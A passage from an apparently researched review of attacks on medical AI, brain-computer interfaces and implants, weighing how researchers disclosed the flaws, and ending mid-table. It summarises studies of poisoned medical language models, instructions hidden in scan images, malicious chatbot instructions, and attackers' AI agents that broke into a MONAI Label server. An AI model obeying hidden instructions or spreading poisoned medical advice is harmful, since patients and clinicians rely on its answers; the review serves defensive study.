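One referee called the poisoning attack somewhat unrealistic because the attacker would need the full training dataset or a chance to swap the model in use. The researchers replied that an attacker could take an existing model, train it on bad advice and distribute it for others to adopt. The reply is reasonable, but it changes who is at risk. A hospital that buys a service from OpenAI is safe from this version of the attack, while one that downloads free models may not be.

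Another referee doubted that malicious instructions were an attack, since the model was only doing what its instructions said. The researchers pointed to custom chatbots, whose developers write instructions that users can't see. The referee accepted this after noting that the study hadn't tested any custom chatbots, and asked the researchers to explain the point to readers. The objection still limits what the results mean. The models would follow harmful orders from a chatbot's developer, so users have good reason to find out who built a medical chatbot before using it. But the study didn't show that an outsider could take over an honest developer's chatbot.

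The same referee asked for a less alarmist abstract because the setting was "somewhat artificial". The researchers disagreed, arguing that people may use a model without knowing that somebody has manipulated it. The published abstract still refers to an "urgent need" for security measures. The researchers also declined to put the two types of attack in the title, but the published title names both.

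The most useful question came from a referee who found it odd that untampered models recommended vaccination so rarely. When the researchers looked into this, they found a mistake in their evaluation code and corrected the results. Attack papers depend on a comparison with normal performance, so an error in the baseline can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

None of the referees asked whether the researchers had told OpenAI or Meta about the attacks on their models. If IEEE S&P or USENIX Security had considered the results a vulnerability, they would have expected the researchers to answer that question.

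### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

These attacks can hurt someone only if the attacker reaches the data or the model, the model gives a wrong answer, and a doctor or patient acts on it. Except for the work on CT-GAN, the studies mostly measured whether the model gave wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how common prompt injection is in practice or what effect it has.

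The studies do support narrower claims. For example, GPT-4o often followed an instruction hidden in a cancer image, and three research classifiers failed on X-rays that a white-box attacker had rebuilt. Developers can use such results to decide what to test. Researchers who want to make broader claims about hospitals also have to explain how an attacker would get the necessary access. Healthcare workers in Chang and colleagues' survey rated white-box access the least feasible capability for most attackers, so studies that assume it, such as Pal and colleagues', need the fullest explanation.

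The most useful missing experiment would measure how attacks on an AI model affect doctors' diagnoses. Researchers could give radiologists a set of scans with the model's answers, some of them corrupted, and record the final diagnoses. If the radiologists overruled nearly all the wrong answers, the attack would matter mainly where no doctor reviews the software's answers. If they often deferred to the software, the danger would be greater than one would expect from the model's error rate, because people would be relying on radiologists to catch errors that they often accept.

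The models in these studies are also old. Clusmann and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2024, and the newest model in the surgical study dates from June 2025. Newer models are not always harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted false labels better than its predecessor, but Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 easier to corrupt than Llama-2. A hospital would have to test the version it uses, and repeat the test after each update.

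### What to release and whom to tell

Researchers made different choices about what to publish, as four of the recent studies show.

| Study | Released | Reason given for the work or its release | Mentions telling a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Prompts, images, models' answers and analysis code | To encourage defences and openness about risks | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wording of the attacks; the videos were already public | To inform regulators and developers before hospitals adopt the models | No |
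| Ghosh and colleagues | Attack code | To expose weaknesses before criminals exploit them | No |
| Pal and colleagues | No code announced | To expose failures before they occur in clinical use | No |

Pal and colleagues had no obvious vendor to tell because they attacked research classifiers. The other three teams attacked commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their papers don't mention contacting these companies, though the teams may have done so.

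Withholding the prompts would have achieved little in the two studies of hidden text. Each attack is a sentence or a label that anyone could write after reading a summary of the paper, and publishing the exact wording lets other researchers repeat the tests on newer models. Telling the companies first would still have been worthwhile. Clusmann and colleagues found that adding a reminder about medical ethics to the request cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, though it didn't help the other models. Anthropic could have told medical customers about this before the paper came out.

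Releasing code matters more for the attack by Ghosh and colleagues because it combines several models and many steps, so ready-made software saves an attacker a lot of work. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the code to produce dangerous diagnoses, but argue that openness will lead to safer medical AI. Their argument would be stronger if they had described giving OpenAI and Google time to test the attack before releasing the code, although advance notice wouldn't have helped people who had already downloaded the open models.

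Researchers who want to share attack code only with vetted people could put it in an archive that requires approval for access, as medical researchers do with patient data. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), the test software and a public breast-cancer dataset are free to download, but the intensive-care version requires approved access through PhysioNet, an archive of medical data.

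Eniolade's results are further evidence that withholding code protects less than it used to. The study gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written description of four standard security tests, including attacks on the model's accuracy and on patients' privacy. The agents had to write all the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The older GPT-4o succeeded in 11.

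The agents had the model file and used well-known methods with step-by-step descriptions. Rebuilding a new and complicated attack from a research paper would be harder. But an agent can also work from a paper's methods section, so researchers who believe their attack code is too dangerous to release should consider whether the methods section is also too dangerous to publish.

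## Laboratory attacks on neurotechnology

To fool a scan reader, an attacker can alter a file that may sit in a hospital archive for days. A brain signal lasts only a fraction of a second, so an attacker who wants to change how a brain-computer interface (BCI) responds to it has to reach it between the electrodes and the computer. Most researchers who attack decoders avoid this problem by using stored recordings.

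### From electrode to output

Many brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) divides an EEG-based BCI into four stages. Hardware records the signal, software cleans it up, a decoder infers the user's intended command, and a program carries it out. Seeing the result then affects the user's brain activity.

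Neurostimulators treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy by sending electrical pulses into the brain through thin wires. A clinician adjusts the pulses by radio, using an external device called a programmer.

Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, treat every component of a BCI, and every connection between components, as a place where an attacker might get in. The main ones are:

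| Part of the system | Possible way in | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A malicious app | Provoke brain responses that reveal something or mislead the decoder |
| Headset or implant | Tampering before delivery | Copy or alter the signal |
| Radio link | Intercepting or imitating messages | Read data or send false commands |
| Decoder | A malicious software update | Produce the wrong output |
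| Programmer or paired phone | Theft or malware | Change the stimulation settings |

### Reading private information

In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tested whether a game could extract secrets from its player. They used the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after someone sees something they are looking for or find meaningful, such as their own name.

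In one study, the attacker sells an app for a gaming headset. At the time, two headset makers, Emotiv and NeuroSky, ran app stores and gave every app the raw EEG signal. Apps could also control what appeared on the screen, so the attacker didn't have to break into anything.

The researchers put an Emotiv headset on 28 computer science students and flashed images at them, including digits, months, bank cards and maps. Software then ranked the possible answers by how strongly each student's brain responded. The best method put the right month of birth first for almost 60% of students, compared with 8% for guessing. The first guess at the first digit of a PIN was right about 20% of the time, twice the rate of chance.

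The researchers also measured how much uncertainty the attack removed. If a question has *n* equally likely answers, the uncertainty (entropy) is log₂ *n* bits, which is 3.58 bits for twelve months. The attack removed 43% of this, leaving about as much uncertainty as a choice among four months. Most of the other reductions were between 10% and 20%. A 15% reduction for a single digit leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven digits.

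Martinovic and colleagues say that they tested the attack in favourable conditions. The students sat still and followed instructions. They had each just chosen a PIN for the experiment and knew they would have to enter its first digit afterwards. An earlier version of the bank test failed because the students recognised all the banks' logos. A later study by Lange, Massart and colleagues, *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, confirmed that an attacker would probably recover part of a PIN but would struggle to recover all of it.

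The threat model is still unusually realistic, because the attacker has only the access that headset makers gave every developer. That also makes the flaw hard to fix. A maker could give apps only selected features of the signal, or add noise to it, but either would make legitimate apps work less well. Withholding the raw signal might not be enough. Bindra (2026) found in *When Certificates Fail* that the processed data inside an EEG decoder identified the person 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance.

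Fixing a leak also does not protect recordings that someone has already collected. Bagley and colleagues warn that these recordings may reveal more as decoders improve. They cite a study in which researchers recognised more than 50 kinds of mental process in brain scans that others had archived for unrelated purposes.

### Misleading the decoder

An EEG speller lets someone type without moving. In a P300 speller, the rows and columns of a grid of characters flash in turn, and the software looks for the row and column that produce the strongest P300 brain response. In another common type, each character flickers at its own frequency, and the frequency of the character the user is looking at shows up in their brain activity.

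In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) made both P300 and flicker spellers produce characters of the attacker's choice. They had white-box access to research decoders and tested the attack on public recordings. On recordings of two people using a P300 speller, the attack produced the chosen character more than 90% of the time on average. It also worked on recordings of eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. For the flicker speller, the researchers chose the eight people out of 35 for whom the speller worked best. The attack succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of them and was somewhat less effective for the other two.

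The added signal had at most about 1% of the power of the original recording. Random noise of similar strength had almost no effect, so the damage came from the shape of the signal.

Such an attack could seriously harm someone who has no other way to communicate. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could change what the person says. Doctors might conclude that a person who gave up on the speller could not communicate at all.

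*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) describes attacks on software that uses EEG as a kind of password. The black-box attacker has a recording of someone's EEG and tries to log in as somebody else, learning only whether the system accepts each attempt. The attacker can make 1,000 attempts per recording session, altering the recording in eight ways. Tapal and Bagley used six public datasets and set the software to reject about 10% of genuine users. The table shows how often the software accepted the wrong person.

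| What people were doing during the recording | Unaltered recording | Altered recording |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Watching rapidly changing images | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% |

The attack's 86% success rate reflects a weakness in the resting-state system, which already accepted almost any stranger's unaltered recording. Altering the recording only made acceptance less likely. Tapal and Bagley make this point and advise against using resting EEG for logins at all. The system based on imagined movements resisted most attacks, though an attacker who had some of its enrolment data succeeded 11% of the time on one dataset.

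Chowdhury and Hossain ran white-box attacks on four decoders, and their results need more explanation. Their table first shows the accuracy of their own decoder falling from 88% to 73%, then gives accuracies of 99.9% to 100% under attacks of three strengths. Another decoder's accuracy rises from 48% without an attack to 99% with one. Chowdhury and Hossain credit their input format, consistent training and averaging several models, but none of these explains why altered signals would be easier to classify than clean ones. The attack uses the correct answer to calculate its changes to the signal, so a decoder trained on altered signals may have learned to infer the answer from those changes. A reviewer should ask about this before accepting that the decoder is robust.

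A mathematical guarantee can also mislead. Bindra tested decoders with a certificate that limits how far a decoder's output can move when someone makes a small change to the signal. A white-box attack reduced one decoder's accuracy by 25.7%, even though the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. The limit was too loose to stop the decoder from choosing a different answer. A manufacturer could therefore respond to a researcher's correct report of a vulnerability by citing a certificate that is also correct.

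### Why a live signal is harder to attack

All four of these decoder studies used stored recordings, which are easier to attack than a live signal for several reasons.

The first difficulty is timing. Earlier attacks on brain signals required the whole recording to calculate what to add, and a live system would already have acted by then. Zhang and colleagues calculated their changes in advance from the user's previous recordings, so an attacker could add them as soon as a new signal began. The attack on the P300 speller quickly lost its effect if the added signal was late, because it has to line up with the flashes on the screen, but the attack on the flicker speller tolerated delays fairly well.

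The attacker also needs to know how the system records and filters the signal. The added signal is different for each electrode, so it may stop working if the cap sits slightly differently the next day. For the flicker speller, Zhang and colleagues calculated the added signal from the first of six blocks of recordings and tested it on the other five. That test doesn't show whether the attack would still work after the cap is removed and put back on. They also kept the added signal within the frequencies that the speller's filters let through, which an outsider might not know.

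Physical access is probably the biggest obstacle. An attacker standing near the user would struggle to produce a different tiny voltage at each electrode, so they would probably need to tamper with the headset, its connection or the computer. An attacker who controls the computer could change the letter after the decoder has chosen it. Altering the brain signal makes more sense if the attacker can reach only the headset or its radio link, or wants the system's records to look normal.

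An attacker can also target the user's senses. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe earlier work on "adversarial stimuli", in which the attacker changes something in the user's surroundings so that the brain's response misleads the decoder. The attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the signal, but has to control what the user sees and has less precise control over the result.

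Finally, a live user who sees the wrong letter may try again, lose concentration or stop using the speller, whereas recorded signals stay the same. These reactions could make an attack more or less effective, and tests on stored data can't show which.

Researchers could test this safely by asking volunteers to type harmless text over several days while the attack runs on the headset's real connection. Until someone does, these studies are better evidence about decoders than about people who use BCIs.

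### Interfering with implanted stimulators

*Brainjacking* (Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, 2016), a paper by neurosurgeons and other researchers, analyzes what an attacker could do with control of someone's brain stimulator. It does not report an attack on a device. It separates blind attacks, which require no knowledge of the patient, from targeted ones. A blind attack might turn the stimulator off, drain its battery or damage brain tissue with excessive stimulation. A targeted attack, which uses knowledge of the patient's condition, might cause pain, impair movement or alter emotions.

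Some targeted attacks would be very difficult. Boing Boing's *Brainjacking* (2016) quotes a passage about one in which the attacker would need continuous control of the implant for a long time and a way to watch the victim. The attacker could hide a wireless relay near the victim instead of staying close, but might have trouble keeping it hidden.

In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Marin, Singelée and colleagues worked out the private radio protocol of a widely used commercial neurostimulator, using inexpensive equipment and no prior knowledge of the protocol. According to Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018), they showed that an attacker could take control of the device. The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) reports that the device's programmer helped them work out the protocol, but that they believed an attacker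 could do so more slowly without that help.

This study has the strongest evidence in this section that an attack could injure someone, because it involved a product that patients have in their bodies. It doesn't show that anyone has attacked a patient. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* describes an attack on a deep brain stimulation system as "currently hypothetical", and a later review, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, still treats wireless control as a theoretical possibility.

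An attacker may also find it easier to target the equipment around the implant. Verdict describes research by the security company Kaspersky Lab and the University of Oxford that found unencrypted data transfers and weak passwords in systems for managing neurostimulators. The passwords are hard to strengthen because a fix that locks out attackers could also lock out a doctor trying to help an unconscious patient in an emergency.

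### How likely are these attacks?

Nobody in this field has good data on how often attacks happen, so researchers mostly argue from what is technically possible. Help Net Security's *Brainjacking* quotes Pycroft and colleagues calling the risk to implant users "small but real", a judgment they based on advances in implants, security research and consumer electronics rather than a count of attacks.

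Schroder and colleagues promise in their abstract to predict how likely each category of threat is, but their tables contain no likelihoods. The tables list risks and mark those unique to BCIs. The researchers sort attacks by the kind of access required, using the categories in CVSS, the scoring system for security flaws. They expect ordinary patients to face mainly unskilled opportunists and well-known people to face more targeted attacks, which is a plausible judgement about attackers' motives but still a judgement.

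Schroder and colleagues also call adversarial attacks on machine learning the primary risk to BCIs, although their table of threats by type of access doesn't include them. An unauthorised change to an implant's settings seems a more immediate danger, because a live signal is much harder to attack.

Bagley and colleagues describe the threats in their review as firmly established or highly probable. Much of their evidence about tampering during manufacture and delivery comes from other products, including network equipment that intelligence agencies intercepted on its way to customers. They also cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks in the first nine months of 2025, but this figure isn't specific to neurotechnology. These cases show that attackers have the skills, but are weaker evidence that they would choose a brain implant over a hospital's billing system, which they can already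 hold to ransom.

Tapal and Bagley call altered or replayed recordings the most credible threat to EEG logins because nobody can yet convincingly imitate a particular person's EEG. They cite a 2018 paper for this, and generative AI has improved greatly since then. Their attacker also has to feed a recording into the system as if it came from a headset, up to 1,000 times. Locking the login after five failures would prevent most of those attempts, but it wouldn't protect the resting-state system, which usually accepts a stranger on the first attempt.

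### Disclosing flaws in implants and headsets

The studies made different choices about what to release.

| Study | Target | Released | Mentions telling the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinovic and colleagues | Commercial gaming headset | Script of the experiment | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Research decoders | Attack code | No obvious maker to tell |
| Tapal and Bagley | Research login systems | Code available on request | No obvious maker to tell |
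| Marin and colleagues | Commercial neurostimulator | Message format, but not the device's name | Not in the abstract |

When Martinovic and colleagues published their paper at USENIX Security in 2012, the conference's call for papers didn't yet mention research ethics. Under its 2026 guidelines, reviewers could have asked why the paper named two headset makers without saying whether either had been warned.

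Marin and colleagues withheld the names of the neurostimulator and its manufacturer to avoid copycat attacks, according to Elektor. But few companies make such devices, and the paper's abstract describes this one as widely used and from a leading manufacturer, so a determined attacker could probably narrow it down to a handful of products.

A small market makes it easier to find the right company to notify. Medtronic's *Product security and cybersecurity* thanks outside researchers by name, including those who followed coordinated disclosure. In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security published a warning about Medtronic's N'Vision programmer, which clinicians use with the company's neurostimulators. Neurotech Reports (2018) says that someone with access to the programmer's memory card could read patients' personal information, and that Medtronic had learned of the flaw from an outside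 party. The department rated the flaw medium severity. The programmer is external equipment, which a company can repair or replace without surgery.

Flaws in the implant itself can take much longer to fix. Schroder and colleagues write that BCIs are designed to stay in the body for 12 to 15 years and that a disabled one requires surgery. They want regulators to require a way to update the software without an operation, with checks that each update is genuine and a way to return to the previous version if an update fails. Without those checks, the update system would give attackers another way in.

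If fixing a flaw requires new hardware, some patients may already be due for an operation. *Direct Electrical Stimulation in Electrocorticographic Brain–Computer Interfaces* lists repeated surgery to replace batteries among the risks of implanted BCIs. A manufacturer could replace the vulnerable part during the same operation, which would spare patients an extra one but might take years to reach everybody. Researchers would have to decide whether to publish while many patients still had the old part. They could reasonably describe the general weakness early and withhold the details for longer.

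The usual stopgap, disconnecting the vulnerable device, doesn't suit every implant. Schroder and colleagues recommend letting patients turn off their BCI's wireless connection when they don't need it. This should work well for a stimulator that runs on its own between appointments. But if an implant sends brain signals wirelessly to a computer that turns them into speech, the patient can't use it to speak while the connection is off. Pycroft and colleagues worried about blind attacks, including ones that turn a stimulator off altogether, so a warning that frightened patients into turning theirs off could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

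Before announcing a flaw, researchers and manufacturers should work out with clinicians what patients can safely do about it. A patient who communicates only through a brain-computer interface (BCI) may have to discuss these options through the vulnerable device, so their doctors would need another way to check that they have understood the patient.

Schroder and colleagues explain that US legislation in 2022 made the FDA's earlier cybersecurity recommendations enforceable. Manufacturers applying to market a new device in the US must now include plans for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale and for informing affected patients. A researcher who finds a flaw in a newer implant can ask the manufacturer to follow its plan.

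People with older implants have less protection. Many of these devices cannot receive new software, even if the manufacturer is still in business and willing to provide it. If the manufacturer has closed, as in Kohno and colleagues' thought experiment, there may be nobody left to act on a security report. Schroder and colleagues want manufacturers to state how long they will support each software update. Implant patients would also benefit from knowing before surgery who will handle security reports if the company stops supporting the device.

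## Case reports: how real flaws were disclosed

Researchers started finding flaws in medical devices before most manufacturers had a plan for receiving security reports, so the researchers had to decide for themselves whom to tell and what to publish. A few of these cases have dated public records that run from the discovery to the repair, if there was one.

### A defibrillator in 2008

In March 2008, a team of computer scientists and a cardiologist announced that they had used radio to take control of an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues presented the full paper, *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, at IEEE S&P that May. Kohno, a member of the team, later co-wrote the thought experiment about the implant whose maker has closed.

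The device was a Medtronic model introduced in 2003. Working in a laboratory, with no patient involved, the researchers recorded its radio exchanges with a clinician's programmer and worked out part of the protocol. They could then read the patient's details, turn off treatment and trigger a shock that doctors use for testing, which can start a dangerous heart rhythm. The New York Times reported that the work required more than $30,000 worth of equipment, placed within two inches of the device.

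The paper named the product and described what an attacker could do, but left out details needed to repeat the attack. The researchers also proposed defences powered by the incoming radio signal, so an attacker couldn't use them to drain the battery. One defence made the implant beep when somebody tried to communicate with it. They tested a prototype inside a bag of bacon and minced beef, which stood in for a human chest.

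A website for patients said there were no known real attacks and that people should keep their devices. Medtronic called the risk low and said its newer implants had better security, but that didn't help people who already had the older one. Still, publishing without a fix probably added little danger, because an attacker who has to get within two inches of someone's chest has simpler ways to hurt them. The paper lacks the dated account of contact with Medtronic that reviewers would now expect.

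### Insulin pumps, 2011 to 2019

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, attacked his own insulin pump and described the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2011. Someone who knew the pump's serial number could send it radio commands to change how much insulin it delivered, and too much insulin can kill. Radcliffe initially withheld the manufacturer's name but identified it as Medtronic three weeks later, complaining that the company had dismissed the problem.

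That October, Barnaby Jack of the security company McAfee demonstrated a stronger attack on Medtronic pumps. It worked from up to 300 feet away and didn't require the serial number. Medtronic said it knew of no real attacks and brought in outside security experts. Two members of Congress had already asked the Government Accountability Office to look into wireless medical devices, and in 2012 the office recommended that the FDA pay more attention to deliberate attacks.

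The vulnerable pumps stayed in use for years. In June 2019, the FDA warned patients about Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps, and the company recalled them. It couldn't adequately fix them with a software update, so it offered replacements. Medtronic had identified about 4,000 US patients still using them. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm.

Two other researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, had kept pressing for action. According to WIRED, they built a phone app that could control the pumps and showed it to the FDA shortly before the recall. They didn't release the app, so the demonstration pressured officials without giving criminals a tool.

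Some patients didn't want a replacement. They had used the same weakness to connect older Medtronic pumps to home-made systems that adjusted insulin automatically. The company's own products at the time did this less well or not at all. A stakeholder analysis that listed only patients at risk from attackers would have missed the patients who relied on the weakness.

Radcliffe's next pump disclosure went more smoothly. While working for the security company Rapid7, he found that the Animas OneTouch Ping, a pump sold by Johnson & Johnson, communicated with its remote control without encryption. Rapid7 contacted the company in April 2016 and brought in CERT/CC, and all three went public in October. Johnson & Johnson wrote to about 114,000 patients in the US and Canada, calling the risk extremely low and explaining how to turn off the radio link or limit the size of a dose. Patients therefore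 got useful advice even though nobody had repaired the pump.

### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude Medical

In 2016, a security company called MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters without telling St. Jude, in return for a fee and a share of any profits. Muddy Waters is known for short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them and profits if it can buy them back for less.

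Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016. The report described two attacks, one that drained an implant's battery and one that appeared to make the implant stop working. Both depended on weaknesses in Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends data from the implant to the patient's doctor. It left out the technical details needed to repeat the attacks. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day, while Abbott's $25 billion takeover of the company was pending.

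MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, admitted that this departed from normal practice but called it the only way to make St. Jude act. She believed that St. Jude had neglected security for years and feared that a private report would lead to a lawsuit that kept patients from learning of the risk. This resembles Kohno and colleagues' example of a company that would sue to silence researchers. MedSec also argued that a share of the profits was a way to cover the cost of its research.

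St. Jude called the report false and misleading and sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation in September. It accused them of frightening patients for profit. It also argued that the battery attack was impractical because an implant's radio reached only about seven feet and the patient would have to stay within range for days.

Some of the evidence in the report was weak. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Kevin Fu, who had also worked on the 2008 defibrillator paper, reproduced the error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crash. They got the same messages from a working defibrillator that wasn't connected to a heart. The screenshots therefore couldn't establish a successful attack, though this didn't prove that the device was secure. In October, Bishop Fox, a security company hired for Muddy Waters' defence, reported that it had confirmed serious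 flaws and carried out attacks from ten feet away.

The FDA settled part of the argument on 9 January 2017, when it confirmed that an attacker could alter the transmitter and use it to send commands to an implant, which could run down the battery or cause incorrect pacing or shocks. It knew of no patients who had been harmed this way. St. Jude began sending transmitters an automatic update the same day, 137 days after Muddy Waters' report.

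A cardiologist on MedSec's board had told patients to unplug their transmitters, so those who followed this advice might not have received the update. The FDA told patients to keep the transmitters connected, both to get the update and because doctors use the data to spot heart problems.

In April 2017, the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude. The FDA found that a security assessment commissioned by the company in 2014 had already identified some of the weaknesses, including a universal code that could unlock implants, and that the company hadn't dealt with them properly. The letter is good evidence for Bone's claim that St. Jude had been slow, but it doesn't show that St. Jude would have ignored a report from MedSec backed by the FDA.

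Changing the pacemakers themselves took longer. In August 2017, a year after the report, the FDA announced it had approved a firmware update (new software for the implant). About 465,000 pacemakers in the US were eligible. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode.

The FDA published failure rates from earlier firmware updates so that doctors could weigh the risks.

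| Possible problem | Rate | Expected number if all 465,000 US devices were updated |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

A pacemaker that fails in a clinic is much less dangerous than one that fails at home, because staff can respond at once. But no patients were known to have been attacked, so even 14 failures would outnumber the known attacks. The FDA let doctors and patients decide when to install the update, and advised against removing pacemakers because of the flaws. Waiting may have been reasonable for some patients who depended on the pacemaker for every heartbeat.

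MedSec could have gone first to the FDA or the Department of Homeland Security. Either could have contacted St. Jude and acted on the findings even if the company had sued MedSec. The main weakness in MedSec's defence is that it treats a private report to the company as the only alternative. The deal with Muddy Waters also gave MedSec a reason to make the flaws sound as frightening as possible, whether or not anybody fixed them. Its supporters can reply that the flaws were real, that MedSec withheld the technical details, and that the company had already had two years to act on the 2014 assessment.

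### Misreading a speed-limit sign

Vehicle cameras raise a different problem, because the manufacturer may not accept that a misled model is a flaw. Researchers at McAfee put a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla's camera, supplied by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, read it as 85. When the driver turned on a cruise-control feature that took its speed from the sign, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked.

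McAfee reported the flaw to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October, then published its findings on 19 February 2020. According to McAfee, both companies were grateful but had no plans to fix the existing system. A newer Mobileye camera wasn't fooled, and Tesla's newer cars no longer used Mobileye's cameras, but owners of the older cars had to catch the system's errors themselves.

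Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could also fool a person, that it didn't regard tricking the camera as an attack, and that the camera wasn't designed for self-driving cars. The last point is the strongest, since a human driver would normally notice a car speeding up to 85 mph on a 35 mph road. Gilmer and colleagues might add that a vandal could steal the sign instead. But McAfee's attacker needed no access to the car, which makes the threat model more realistic than most in laboratory work on scan readers.

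Tesla had drawn a similar line between ordinary software flaws and weaknesses in the model's perception in 2019, when Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported several attacks on the Autopilot system. The company said it had already fixed the software flaws that let the researchers into the car's computer. It dismissed another result, in which small stickers on the road steered the car towards the wrong lane, as unrealistic because a driver can take over at any time.

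A driver's ability to override the system is a reasonable defence only while the driver is paying attention. The same applies when the maker of an AI scan reader relies on radiologists to catch its mistakes.

### MONAI Label, where the attackers came first

MONAI Label is a free server program that uses AI to help researchers and radiologists mark up medical images. Research teams also use it to prepare data for training new models. In September 2026, an attacker's AI agents found a flaw in it that the developers didn't know about.

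Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that an attacker gave AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to gain command-line access. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program built for authorised security testing. Most of their attempts failed, including one that took 16 hours and another that tried more than 30,000 password combinations. But on a server running MONAI Label, they went from mapping the program to writing files on the machine in about 11 minutes.

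The agents needed longer to gain full administrative control of the server, which they did in a separate session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

Amazon learned of the attack because the attacker had left Cairn's control panel open to the internet with no password. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that Amazon contacted MONAI Label's maintainers and worked with a government partner to notify the affected organisations. Amazon didn't name the universities. It linked the attacker to China with moderate confidence, mainly because of the language of the prompts, the time-zone settings and the choice of targets.

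Jack (2026), in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968*, gives dates for the later stages of the response, which fit together with the other reports as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The attacker's campaign begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attacker's control panel |
| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the public source code |
| 18 November | They publish an advisory, but no fixed version is ready to install |
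| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report |
| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6 with the fix |
| 23 November | CISA lists the flaw as exploited and gives federal agencies three days to act |
| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 fixes two more critical flaws |

The fix was in the public code for 34 days before users could install a release that included it. An attacker watching the project could have worked out the flaw from the change, while most hospitals and universities wouldn't have known there was a flaw. The Hacker News reports that on 21 November the newest installable version still dated from 2024. The people who prepare releases for a small open-source project may have other jobs, but this gap was probably the most avoidable part of the delay.

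There was also a good case for warning users earlier, since at least one attacker already knew about the flaw. Users could have protected themselves without a patch by turning on the login feature, which is off by default, and blocking outside access. The maintainers could have urged them to do this without explaining why. The opposing argument is that other attackers would have learned from any warning where to look, and an AI agent had needed only 11 minutes. But the protective steps were simple, and users had no other way to learn that they needed them.

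Publishing a flaw before users can protect themselves puts them at risk. Starks (2026), in *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR*, reports a security company's finding that attacks on OpenEMR, a widely used medical-records program, began within 24 hours of its flaws being made public. A medical-records system is also much harder to take offline than a research server.

The damage in the MONAI Label case is only partly known. The attacker took over one university's server. Greig reports that a second university was breached through the same flaw, but The Hacker News says Amazon believes this and hasn't confirmed it. None of the accounts mentions altered scans or injured patients.

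The flaw was an ordinary programming mistake in how the server stored uploaded files, so the maintainers could fix it without retraining a model. But the case makes it more believable that attackers can alter training data, as research on data poisoning assumes. Few of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders access to their training data, and the universities presumably didn't mean to either. An intruder with full control of a labelling server could still change the images or labels that a future diagnostic model learns from.

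### The hospital flaw that Google didn't identify

When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, it said the model had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, notes that Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched it.

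The security company Wiz was using the model in Scan for Good, a free programme that looks for weaknesses in public services and other essential organisations. Luttwak and Nagli (*Scan for Good*, 2026) write that Wiz checks its findings and works with the affected organisations on repairs, and that this has led to hundreds of fixes. CISA has also advised the programme. Somebody therefore probably told the software's vendor about this flaw, but neither account confirms that or gives a date.

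If the software was still vulnerable, Google had good reason not to name it. But without the name, outsiders couldn't check a claim that also advertised a new product. Google could have said whether the vendor had a fix and when to expect the details, neither of which would have helped an attacker much.

Secrecy may also protect this flaw for less time than it would have a year earlier. If only the newest model could find it, rediscovery was unlikely while Google limited access to a small group of defenders. But Google planned to offer the model to paying customers later, and other companies' models were improving, so the vendor needed to finish its repair before more people could find the flaw.

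### Comparing the cases

| Case | How it became public | What was withheld | Remedy | Known harm from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
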